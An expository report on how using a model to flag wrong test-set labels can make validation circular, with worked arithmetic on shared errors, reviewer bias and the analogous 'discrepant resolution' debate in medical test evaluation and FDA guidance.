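# Model-assisted relabeling of test sets and the risk of circular validation

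## How a model helps correct a test set, and where the process can become circular

Model-assisted relabeling uses a machine-learning model to find wrong answers in a test set so that people can correct them. A test set is a collection of items (photographs, exam questions, passages of text) that developers keep out of a model's training and use to score it afterwards. Each item has a gold label, the answer recorded as correct, and a model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches that label. Accuracy figures therefore depend on the gold labels being correct, but some are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported label errors in ten standard test sets and warned that a slight increase in errors could lead developers to choose the wrong model.

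The model that helps correct a test set is often one that the test set exists to score, or a close relative of one. Validation can then become circular, because the model is scored against labels that its own predictions, or those of a similar model, helped to determine. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case from research on search engines, where this worry is familiar. If the ten documents that a search engine ranks highest counted as the relevant ones by definition, the engine would get a perfect score whatever it returned. Correcting a test set with human reviewers is much less circular than this, but how much less has yet to be determined.

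### Why gold labels are wrong

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers have scored image classifiers on its 50,000-image validation set for more than a decade. One of those images shows a feather boa, but its gold label is "quill".

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) uses that photo as an example of a systematic fault. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and used the search term as the proposed label for every picture returned. Crowdworkers then saw a grid of pictures for a single class and ticked the ones that contained it, without being told what the other classes were. A person who looks at feathers and has to decide only whether "quill" fits may well say yes, but would probably choose differently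 if offered both "quill" and "feather boa".

Other gold labels are wrong, or at least unfair, because the image contains several objects and the label names only one. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators review 10,000 of the images. Of these, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes, and in 650 of those, most annotators picked a main object other than the one in the gold label. A classifier that answers "desk" for a photo of a desk with a monitor on it is marked wrong if the label is "monitor". A few classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

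Test sets written by specialists rather than crowdworkers also contain mistakes, and some answers go out of date. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of a difficult question set called Humanity's Last Exam, points out that a wrong answer key can make a model lose points for a valid answer. More awkwardly, it can also give a model points for reproducing the mistake.

The obvious way to correct a test set is to check everything by hand, but few maintainers will do that much work. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the ImageNet validation set with seven annotators they had trained themselves. They kept finding cases that their guidelines did not cover, rewrote class definitions halfway through, and then began another pass over images they had already done. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of images had more than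 one valid class, and 3.8% had none.

Auditors therefore use a model to choose which labels to check, which saves work. For one music-streaming task, *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) estimated that auditors would need roughly 5,000 random checks to catch 80% of the errors, but roughly 3,000 if a model ranked the items by how likely each label was to be wrong. Simple disagreement between a model's prediction and the label is also a good signal. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) took the ImageNet images on which all 66 classifiers in a group disagreed with the gold label and checked them against the labels from the full re-annotation. The gold label was wrong for 61% of these images, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

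### From prediction to corrected label

In the usual procedure, someone runs a strong classifier over the whole test set. This is the auditing model, the model or group of models whose predictions determine which gold labels are reviewed. A script compares each prediction with the gold label. An item is disputed if the two differ and undisputed if they match. Suppose the auditing model labels the feather boa photo "feather boa". This differs from the gold label, so the script adds the photo to the list of disputed items.

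A reviewer, the person who decides which answer is right, then opens the photo. The reviewer can change the label to "feather boa", keep "quill", or remove the photo from the test set if no answer seems defensible. Here the correct label is "feather boa", so the reviewer should change it. Finally, the maintainers score every model again on the updated labels, which gives each model a corrected score. Models that answered "feather boa" gain a point on this photo, and models that answered "quill" lose one. If reviewers check the disputed items and leave all other labels unchanged, the procedure is called disputed-only review.

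Studies differ most in how they decide which questions to flag. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on a visual test of 1,500 questions and listed the 134 on which all readable answers agreed on an option other than the gold one. They call these questions candidates and leave the verdict to human review, which is sensible because such flags can often be wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which a majority of models disagreed with the gold label. An automated verifier with web search checked 998 of them, confirmed 238 as label errors and dismissed 653, about two thirds of those checked, as false alarms.

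Reviewers are fallible too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which a model's answer had been marked wrong and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. Guo compared two independent human relabelings of the ImageNet validation set and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

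### Five outcomes for one photo

If we ignore reviewer error for now and assume that the photo has one true answer, "feather boa", the gold label and the auditing model's answer can agree or disagree with the truth and with each other in five ways. The row with "quill" as the label and "feather boa" as the model's answer is the example used so far, and the other rows are variations on it.

| Outcome | Gold label | Auditing model's answer | Does disputed-only review open the item? |
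|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | feather boa | feather boa | No |
| Both wrong, same answer (shared error) | quill | quill | No |
| Model right, label wrong | quill | feather boa | Yes |
| Label right, model wrong | feather boa | quill | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | quill | fur coat | Yes |

A shared error is an undisputed item on which the auditing model's answer matches the gold label but both are wrong. The script that compares answers with labels cannot distinguish it from an item on which both are right.

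Reviewing only the disputed items can raise the auditing model's score but cannot lower it. An item is disputed when the model's answer differs from the gold label, so the model starts with no points on any of these items. The corrections that would lower its score are all among the shared errors, where the model's answer matches a wrong label, and nobody reviews those. A better classifier that answers "feather boa" on a shared error therefore still loses the point after the review.

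A classifier can make the same labeling mistakes as a crowdworker. With 1,000 classes to choose from, the two would rarely pick the same wrong answer by chance, but their mistakes have common causes. ImageNet's makers produced the training labels by the same process as the validation labels, so a classifier trained on pictures from a search for "quill" may learn to give that answer for a feather boa. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that, on wrongly labeled items, higher-capacity models were better than smaller ones at matching the original labels and worse at matching the corrected ones. Models also share errors with each other. When two of the models that Degtiarev and colleagues tested were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% after a random shuffle of the questions. A second auditing model of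 the same kind therefore provides less independent checking than it seems to.

Guo's figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong labels the model shares. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of modest strength, disagrees with the gold label on a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those labels are wrong. Using it as the auditor would therefore flag wrong labels on about 7% of all images, while 11.1% of all images have a wrong label. The remaining 4% or so, more than a third of all the wrong labels, are shared errors. Flagging only the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong would waste less of the reviewers' time, but those images contain only about a fifth of the wrong labels. A stronger model may do better than ResNet-50, and the estimate assumes that the re-annotation is correct.

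### Four routes for the model's answers into the labels

The process can become circular through the choice of items, as just described. The auditing model's predictions determine which items reviewers see, so an old label that the model agrees with is treated as correct. Beyer and colleagues, for instance, kept the original ImageNet label without review wherever all their models agreed with it.

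The list of candidate labels can also make the process circular. Reviewers can hardly keep 1,000 class names in mind, so the people running a correction usually show them a few label proposals, which are candidate answers, often from a model, for the reviewer to accept or reject. Tsipras and colleagues built their list from the five highest-ranked predictions of ten models plus the existing label, about 14 candidates per image, and then had annotators narrow it down. If the right answer is "feather boa" and the list omits it, a reviewer can reject "quill" but has no way to record the correct label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, showed annotators the top 20 model predictions for each image. They acknowledge that this may introduce bias, but say it prevented many omissions of the kind found in the original labels.

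Seeing the model's answer may also sway the reviewer, even with a complete list. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by having crowdworkers assign themes to 200 quotes from community conversations. Some groups worked alone and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and spurious themes. The average F1 was .47 against the unassisted labels and .79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions.

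That is a large effect, but it comes from a task on which reasonable people differ, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might be harder to sway. Identifying an object in a photo, such as a feather boa, leaves less room for suggestion. Kisel and colleagues had annotators take a second look at images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. The annotators saw GPT-4o's answer among other candidates, without knowing where it came from, and adopted it or added it to the label in roughly half the cases. They were therefore not accepting it automatically, but we can't tell from this figure how many labels they would have changed on a second look without seeing GPT-4o's answer. Volkov and colleagues also hid the source of the predictions, but still concede that the predictions may "nudge" annotators.

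Finally, deleting items can also favor the auditing model. If the reviewer cannot decide about the photo and removes it, the model's accuracy goes up because it had been marked wrong there. Meanwhile, the wrong labels that match the model's own errors stay in the set and still count as correct answers. Beyer and colleagues dropped 3,163 images that ended up with no label. The effect on comparisons between models can be small. *From Small to Large* (2026) removed 125 medical questions after a language model audited their answer keys. All twelve tested models gained two to three points, and their order stayed the same except that one of two tied models moved ahead. The deletions barely affected the ranking but noticeably changed the estimate of how often each model gets medical questions right.

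The choice of items to review and the list of candidate labels matter most for circularity, and whoever designs the correction fixes both before review begins. A stubborn expert can resist a bad suggestion, and a maintainer can publish the deleted items for others to inspect, but an expert can't correct the label of a photo they are never shown.

### A better test set that still favors one model

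Maintainers should still correct the old labels, because keeping them also favors some models. On images where annotators chose a different main object, Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers still predicted the ImageNet label far more often than a random choice among the objects would, presumably because they had learned quirks of how the dataset was built. An uncorrected test set rewards models for learning those quirks. Changing "quill" to "feather boa" also removes a real error, regardless of which model flagged it.

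Whether a corrected test set has more accurate labels is a separate question from whether its remaining errors affect all models equally. Suppose a test set has 100 wrong labels, and reviewing only the labels that the auditing model disputes fixes 70 of them. The other 30 remain because the model gives the same wrong answers. The labels are more accurate overall, but the auditing model gets credit for 30 wrong answers, while a rival that answers those items correctly is marked wrong on all of them. If the rival's true lead is small enough, the corrected test set will rank it below the auditing model.

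## What correcting only the disputed items does to scores

The size of the auditing model's advantage depends on the number of shared errors and can be found by counting. Assume again that each item has one true answer, and for now that the reviewer always finds it. Every item then belongs to one of the five groups in the feather boa table. Let *a* to *e* be the groups' shares of the test set, which add up to 1. The formulas that use these letters are original to this report.

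| Share | Group | Is the auditing model right? | Point on the original labels? | Point after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Both right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *b* | Shared error | No | Yes | Yes |
| *c* | Only the model right | Yes | No | Yes |
| *d* | Only the label right | No | No | No |
| *e* | Both wrong, different answers | No | No | No |

The auditing model's true accuracy is *a* + *c*. On the original labels it scores *a* + *b*, because it gets a point whenever its answer matches the label. The reviewer then checks the items in *c*, *d* and *e* and records the right answer for each. This adds only *c* to the model's score, bringing it to *a* + *b* + *c*. Since *c* is never negative, correction can't lower the score. The corrected score overstates the model's true accuracy by *b*, the share of items where the model's answer and the original label have the same error.

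In a test set of 1,000 items with counts *a* = 915, *b* = 20, *c* = 35, *d* = 25 and *e* = 5, the model is right on 950 items, or 95.0%. It scores 93.5% on the original labels and 97.0% on the corrected ones. The reviewer has fixed 40 of the 60 wrong labels, but the model's score has gone from 1.5 points too low to 2.0 points too high.

This happens because two faults in the original labels partly offset each other. The model lost 35 points on correct answers and gained 20 on wrong ones. Reviewing only the disputed items restores the 35 points but leaves the 20 in place. In general, the corrected score is further from the truth than the original whenever *c* is less than twice *b*. Evaluators of medical tests call the same procedure discrepant resolution, and Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, likewise found that either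 the original or the corrected figure can be closer to the truth.

The review records are not enough to determine *b*. They list a verdict for each of the 65 disputed items, but nobody opened the 935 undisputed ones. The corrected score is 97.0% whether 5 or 50 of those 935 are shared errors, but the model's true accuracy is 96.5% in the first case and 92.0% in the second. Disputed-only review therefore gives only an upper limit on the model's accuracy, and a better estimate requires someone to check at least some of the undisputed items.

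### A flawless model can come second

A second model that answers every item correctly would score 1 − *b* on the corrected labels, because it is marked wrong on each shared error. Its true lead over the auditing model is the auditing model's whole error rate, *b* + *d* + *e*. Its measured lead is (1 − *b*) − (*a* + *b* + *c*) = *d* + *e* − *b*. This is too small by 2*b* because each shared error is wrongly marked correct for the auditing model and wrongly marked incorrect for the second model.

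With 20 shared errors, the flawless model scores 98.0% and the auditing model scores 97.0%. The flawless model's lead has shrunk from five points to one, but it still ranks first. The order reverses when *b* is greater than *d* + *e*, which happens when more than half of the auditing model's errors are shared with the label.

Suppose instead that *a* = 935, *b* = 40, *c* = 15, *d* = 5 and *e* = 5. The auditing model is still right on 950 items and the test set still starts with 60 wrong labels, but 40 of the model's 50 mistakes now match the label.

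| Test set | Model | True accuracy | On the original labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 shared errors | Auditing model | 95.0% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| 20 shared errors | Flawless model | 100% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 40 shared errors | Auditing model | 95.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 40 shared errors | Flawless model | 100% | 94.0% | 96.0% |

After correction, a model that makes no mistakes still trails the auditing model by three points. The review did not cause this gap, which was 3.5 points under the original labels. Correction adds *c* to the auditing model's score and *c* + *e* to the flawless model's, so it can only narrow the false gap between them. It cannot remove the part of the gap that comes from *b*.

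A reversal this extreme is unlikely when the auditing model is weak. ResNet-50 disagrees with a quarter of the ImageNet labels, and most of those labels are correct, which puts *d* at about 18% of all images. The rough estimate of its shared errors was only 4%, so a flawless classifier would still score far above it. A reversal becomes more likely as the auditing model improves, because better training removes many of the mistakes a model makes on its own but may leave those it learned from labels with the same faults. Near the top of a leaderboard, *d* + *e* can be so small that a few shared errors are enough to cause a reversal.

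By the same arithmetic, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − *b*, so any higher score must include some points for matching wrong labels.

### Rivals that make mistakes of their own

Real rivals are not flawless, and they can fare worse under disputed-only review. After a perfect review, the only wrong labels left are the shared errors, so any model's score can be off only on those items. On a shared error, a rival gains an unearned point if it repeats the wrong answer and loses a point if it answers correctly. Any other answer is wrong and is scored as wrong.

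The bias in a rival's corrected score is therefore the share of the test set on which it repeats a shared error, minus the share on which it gives the right answer instead of the shared error. A near copy of the auditing model repeats almost every shared error and has a bias close to +*b*, while the flawless model has a bias of −*b*. The auditing model repeats every shared error by definition, so no rival can have a larger bias. The corrected set therefore either measures the gap between a rival and the auditing model correctly or favors the auditing model.

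A rival model gets 960 items right on the test set with 20 shared errors, while the auditing model gets 950 right.

| Group | Items | Rival is right | Rival repeats the original wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: auditing model and label both right | 915 | 908 | – |
| *b*: shared error | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| *c*: auditing model right, label wrong | 35 | 16 | 12 |
| *d*: label right, auditing model wrong | 25 | 22 | – |
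| *e*: both wrong, different answers | 5 | 2 | 1 |

On the original labels, the rival scores 94.7% and the auditing model 93.5%, a lead of 1.2 points for the rival, close to its true lead of 1.0. Correcting forty labels raises the rival to 95.2% and the auditing model to 97.0%, which wrongly ranks the auditing model first.

The reviewer did nothing wrong, and the score changes in *c* are fair. The auditing model gained 35 points there, while the rival gained 16 and lost 12. But *c* by construction contains only wrong labels on which the auditing model is right. The rival's best chance to improve relative to the auditing model was in *b*, whose 20 wrong labels no reviewer checked. If they had been corrected, the rival would have gained 12 points and lost 4, and the auditing model would have lost all 20.

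These numbers are invented, and a rival that shared more of the auditing model's errors would be at less of a disadvantage. Simulations of medical tests in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* support this. The measured difference between two tests was strongly biased only if one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other test's did not. An auditing model trained on the old labels and a rival trained some other way could easily fit that description. Two models with similar training might stay in the same order.

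### Does the model beat the annotators?

Correcting only the disputed items leaves one comparison accurate, the one between the auditing model and the original labels. The model's true accuracy is *a* + *c* and the original labels' is *a* + *d*, so the model's true lead is *c* − *d*. If the original labels are scored against the corrected ones as if they were another model's answers, they get *a* + *b* + *d*, while the auditing model gets *a* + *b* + *c*. The difference is still *c* − *d*, because both scores include the same unearned credit, *b*, for the shared errors.

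In the set with 20 shared errors, the original labels are 94.0% accurate but score 96.0% against the corrected labels, and the auditing model is 95.0% accurate but scores 97.0%. With 40 shared errors, the scores are 98.0% for the original labels and 99.0% for the model. The scores are too high in both sets, but the model's one-point lead is correct. Counting the disputed items that the model and the annotators each got right is therefore enough to show which is more accurate.

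"The annotators" here refers to that test set's original labels. ImageNet's labels came from a search term and a crowdworker selecting pictures in a grid. A model that is right more often than such labels on the disputed items has outperformed that labeling process on those items, but a careful specialist might still outperform the model.

The result also holds only for accuracy. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López et al., 2026) gives a counterexample in which two classifiers label ten items as positive or negative. They disagree on three items, only one of which is in fact positive. One classifier labels all three positive, and the other labels all three negative. The second classifier is right on two of the three, so its accuracy is 10 percentage points higher, whatever the true labels of the other seven items.

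F1 behaves differently, because it depends on how many of the real positives a classifier finds. Suppose four of the ten items are positive, and one of those four is a disputed item. If the other three are among the items that both classifiers marked negative, the bolder classifier has an F1 of 0.20 and the cautious one has 0. If the other three are among the items that both marked positive, the bolder classifier has 0.80 and the cautious one 0.86. The classifier with the higher F1 changes even though the verdicts on the disputed items stay the same.

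Such cases are common enough to matter. Over 28 batches of 500 items, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculated that, with all disagreements settled, either classifier could still lead by 0.01 or more in F1 in an average of about a fifth of pairs. The known labels don't determine how these pairs rank, though many of the rankings may be right. Still, a team that reports F1 can't rely on the cancellation and may have to label some of the agreed items too.

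### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has been perfect. Let *q* be the share of *c* on which the reviewer accepts the model's answer, which is the right decision there. Let *p* and *r* be the shares of *d* and *e* on which the reviewer accepts it, which is the wrong one. The auditing model's corrected score becomes *a* + *b* + *qc* + *pd* + *re*, and its bias is

*b* + *pd* + *re* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

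With a perfect reviewer, *q* = 1 and *p* = *r* = 0, so the overstatement is just *b*. A reviewer who defers to the model increases it. For example, if there are 20 shared errors, a reviewer who accepts all of the model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones adds 10 items from *d* and 2 from *e* to those 20. This raises the model's score to 98.2%, which is 3.2 points too high.

The last term lowers the bias, which turns negative when the correct model answers that the reviewer rejects outnumber the shared errors and wrongly accepted answers combined. With 20 shared errors and no wrong acceptances, the reviewer would have to reject at least 21 of the 35 correct answers, which means a *q* of 40% or less. This might happen if the reviewer keeps the old label unless the case against it is obvious, or fails to follow the model's reasoning on hard questions. With 40 shared errors and 15 items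 in *c*, the bias would stay positive even if the reviewer rejected every model answer.

Crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues leaned heavily toward the model's choices. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the same quotes. When workers saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen. One of those versions marked them as coming from AI. The number of quotes assigned a theme about basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

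The value of *p* can't be calculated from these figures because the experiment had no independent answer key. Some of the extra acceptances may be cases in which GPT-4 had noticed a theme that people working alone had missed. Those would raise *q*, which is an improvement, while the rest would raise *p*. On a task as loose as picking themes, it would be surprising if better judgment alone had doubled acceptance.

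A reviewer who makes mistakes can still show whether the model or the annotators are more accurate, provided the mistakes are equally likely whichever side is right. Ignoring *e*, suppose the reviewer picks the wrong side in a share *x* of the disputes. The model's measured lead is then (1 − 2*x*)(*c* − *d*), which has the same sign as its true lead as long as the reviewer is right more than half the time. For example, a reviewer who is wrong in a fifth of the disputes would turn a lead of 10 items into a lead of 6.

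A reviewer who favors the model can make it look more accurate than the labels when it is less accurate. Suppose the model is right on 25 disputed items (*c*) and the labels are right on 35 (*d*). If the reviewer accepts all 25 of the model's correct answers and 14 of its 35 wrong ones, the review credits the model with 39 items and the labels with 21. The model then appears to lead by 18 items when it trails by 10. Maintainers can reduce this risk by showing reviewers the two answers in random order without their sources, though reviewers may still choose a persuasive wrong answer.

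### More than one auditing model

Maintainers can also try to reduce *b* by running several models and flagging an item when any of them disagrees with the label. A wrong label then goes unreviewed only if every model agrees with it.

With 60 wrong labels and 20 shared errors, the auditing model repeats a third of the wrong labels. If a second model also repeats a third and its errors are independent of the first model's, about 7 shared errors remain. Another such model would reduce that to about 2. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 20 of the 60 wrong labels are tempting, like "quill" for a feather boa, and any model repeats each of these with 90% probability and each of the other 40 with 5% probability. Each model still repeats a third of the wrong labels on average, but two models now leave about 16 shared errors and three leave about 15.

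The models in this example err on the same items because those items are hard for all of them, not because they copy each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who made it about independently developed versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in programs written by AI agents, with 429 coincident failures where about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Extra auditing models therefore help only to the extent that different items are hard for each. Choosing stronger models may not achieve that, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

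The rule for flagging items also matters. If an item goes to review only when most of the models disagree with its label, a single model with the right answer can't trigger a review. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Flagging an item when any model disagrees with its label would let a single correct model trigger a review, but it would also give reviewers more items to check, because each added model makes its own mistakes.

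Under that rule, an item escapes review only if every model on the panel gave the label's answer. Any wrong labels that remain therefore raise every panel member's score by the same amount, and this increase cancels when we subtract one member's score from another's. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, accuracy differences within the panel are exact. But when a model that joins the leaderboard later answers one of these mislabeled items correctly, it loses a point that every panel member keeps.

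## The same problem in medical testing

In the 1990s, microbiologists argued over disputed-only review, which they called discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. The argument centered on tests for chlamydia, the most common sexually transmitted bacterial infection. Laboratories had relied on cell culture, growing the bacterium from a patient's specimen. Newer tests such as PCR (polymerase chain reaction) copy the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. Researchers compared these tests with culture to measure their accuracy.

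Culture rarely gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, point out that many supposed false positives from the newer tests were infections that culture had missed. A good test therefore looked worse than it was, just as a classifier loses a point for correctly answering "feather boa" when the label is "quill".

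Researchers tried to fix this with a third test, the resolver. They ran it only on specimens where the new test and culture disagreed, replaced culture's result wherever the resolver contradicted it, and scored the new test again. In this report's terms, the new test corresponds to the auditing model, culture to the source of the gold labels, and the resolver to the reviewer. According to Alonzo and Pepe, laboratories had used this method since at least 1984, for infections ranging from gonorrhea to hepatitis C, and the first concerns about it were published in 1996.

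Medical researchers usually report a test's sensitivity and specificity rather than just its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Researchers need both because infections are often rare. If 5% of patients are infected, a test that always comes back negative is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

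### A coin toss that raises the score

McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, showed the flaw with a hypothetical test for cytomegalovirus. Of 1,000 samples, 40 were positive on the new test but negative on the reference. McAdam tossed a coin to decide the result for each of these 40. Apparent sensitivity rose by 0.9 percentage points to 92.1%, and apparent specificity rose by 2.3 percentage points to 97.5%.

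These percentages fit a study in which both tests are positive on 155 samples, both are negative on 790, and only the reference is positive on the remaining 15. The table uses those counts and adds a resolver that is always positive.

| How the 40 samples are settled | Samples changed to "infected" | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retested | 0 | 155/170 = 91.2% | 790/830 = 95.2% |
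| Coin toss | 20 | 175/190 = 92.1% | 790/810 = 97.5% |
| Resolver that is always positive | 40 | 195/210 = 92.9% | 790/790 = 100% |

Whenever the coin lands on "infected", one of the new test's false positives becomes a true positive. This raises sensitivity by adding one to the top and bottom of its fraction, and raises specificity by taking one from the bottom of its fraction. When the coin lands on "uninfected", nothing changes. McAdam concludes that any resolver, however bad, can only raise the new test's scores or leave them unchanged. A coin toss contains no information about the virus, so the higher scores are no evidence that the test works.

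Retesting the other 15 samples would have the same one-way effect, as reviewing disputed items does for an auditing model.

### Two missed infections in a real study

Alonzo and Pepe show how much the untested agreements can matter, using results that Wu and colleagues published in 1991 from 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay, which detects the bacterium's proteins. Culture was the reference test and PCR was the resolver.

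The immunoassay and culture disagreed on ten specimens. The immunoassay's sensitivity was 87.0% against culture alone, and rose to 92.3% when PCR was used to settle the disagreements. But Wu and colleagues' data also included PCR results for the 294 specimens that both tests had found negative, and PCR found two of those positive.

Alonzo and Pepe then used what they call a composite reference standard, which counts a person as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, regardless of the immunoassay result. Against this standard, the immunoassay's sensitivity was 82.8%, lower than either earlier figure. Part of the drop comes from a specimen that was positive by culture and negative by PCR, which the composite counts as an infection. The two infections that culture and the immunoassay had both missed account for about six percentage points of it.

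Two specimens out of 294 can have such a large effect because the composite found only 29 infected people in the study. If nine of the 294 had been positive, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%. Specificity barely depends on these specimens, since there are so many uninfected people. It was 99.0% by both discrepant resolution and the composite, and Alonzo and Pepe calculate that it would still be 98% if half of the 294 had been positive.

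### Is it worse than trusting culture?

Culture-based scores are biased too, so either set of figures could be closer to the truth. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, examined a common version of the method in which laboratories retest only specimens that are negative in culture and positive on the new test. They found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone as the reference. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on culture's specificity.

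To see why, imagine a clinic with 1,000 patients, 50 of them infected. Culture finds 40 of the infections. The new test finds 45, including 36 of those 40, with no false positives. A perfect resolver then confirms the nine infections that only the new test found.

| Measure | True value | Against culture | After retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, if culture has no false positives | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
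| Sensitivity, if culture has 10 false positives | 90.0% | 72.0% | 76.3% |
| Specificity, in both cases | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

Culture's ten false positives are only about 1% of the 950 uninfected patients. The new test is correctly negative on all ten, but they count as infections it missed, and nobody retests them because the laboratory checks only culture's negatives. Retesting disagreements in both directions, as disputed-only review does, would remove these ten errors and bring the estimated sensitivity to 91.8% in both cases. The remaining 1.8 points of bias come from the one infection that both tests missed.

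In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu, the method's most persistent critic, rejected the claim that the bias in specificity is small and objected on principle to giving a new test any part in determining who is infected. *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000) added that the estimates are too high even under the best conditions, and that the resolver is usually a "sister test" of the new one. If stray DNA contaminates a specimen, for example, two DNA-amplification tests may both come back positive, in which case the resolver confirms the new test's mistake.

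In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles (1998) calculated that the bias is usually positive. Its size and direction depend on the sensitivity and specificity of all three tests. The proportion of abnormal specimens also strongly affects the bias in sensitivity when that proportion is low, as the 29 infected people in the Wu data suggest.

Green and colleagues have a fair point, since resolved figures can be closer to the truth than culture-based ones. But a laboratory can't tell whether this is true of its own figures, because that depends on specimens it has not retested. The practice continued despite this problem. After a letter to the journal described how common it still was among chlamydia researchers, McAdam (2001), in *Author's Reply*, called the news "surprising and disappointing".

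### The FDA's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic tests before companies can sell them. It put the question to four of its advisory panels in 1998 and published draft advice in 2003. The final version, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), is not legally binding. It calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" and tells companies not to use results altered by this method to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement with another test.

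The FDA sets two requirements for an unbiased estimate. The resolver must be a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition. The company must also apply it to at least some of the specimens on which the two tests agree. Companies may still investigate disagreements if they report the findings separately and leave the original results unchanged. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports retests of the disagreements but does not recalculate the panel's performance.

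Discrepant resolution is cheaper, however, and some researchers still use it. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* settled disagreements by a two-out-of-three vote in which the new test counted as one vote. The researchers cited limits on budget and time.

The FDA illustrates the problem with 220 invented subjects, 51 of whom have the condition.

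| New test | Comparison test | Subjects | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests disagree on nine subjects, and the new test is right on eight of them. If a company revises the comparison results to count those eight as agreements, agreement rises from 211 subjects (95.9%) to 219 (99.5%). But both tests are wrong on seven of the subjects on which they agree, so the new test is right on only 212 subjects, or 96.4%. The revision replaces a figure that was about half a point too low with one that is more than three points too high.

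According to the guidance, discrepant resolution with a reference standard can show which test is right more often but not "how much more". This seems to conflict with the earlier result that the accuracy difference between model and labels is exactly *c* − *d*. In the FDA's example, *c* is eight subjects and *d* is one, so the new test is right on seven more of the 220 subjects, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The nine resolved disagreements are enough to calculate this difference, and the seven shared errors don't affect it.

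The FDA's statement is too broad for overall accuracy within one study, but it is correct for sensitivity and specificity. Among the disputed subjects who have the condition, the new test is right about five and the comparison test about one, a difference of four. The difference in sensitivity is four divided by the number of subjects who have the condition. The true number is 51, which gives 7.8 percentage points. A company that retested only disagreements would count 46 and get 8.7 points, because it would miss the six subjects with the condition whom both tests called negative and include the one without it whom both called positive.

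The appendix to the guidance says more precisely that the "relative magnitude" of the difference is unknown. Judging by the disagreements alone, the new test appears to make one error and the comparison test eight. Including the seven errors they share raises the totals to eight and fifteen, so the new test makes about half as many errors as the comparison test, not an eighth.

The accuracy difference also does not carry over to other groups of people. In a second version of the example, the FDA quadruples the number of subjects without the condition without changing either test's performance, and the new test's lead in accuracy falls from 3.2 to 2.2 points. A model's lead over its annotators can similarly change from one test set to another only because the mix of items differs.

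### Reviewing a sample of the undisputed items

Hawkins and colleagues credit Meier (1998) with a practical way to check agreements by resolving a random sample of them along with all the disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues also worked out how to calculate estimates and margins of error from this design. For each combination of results on the two tests, laboratories find the share of sampled specimens with the disease and multiply it by that combination's share of the whole study.

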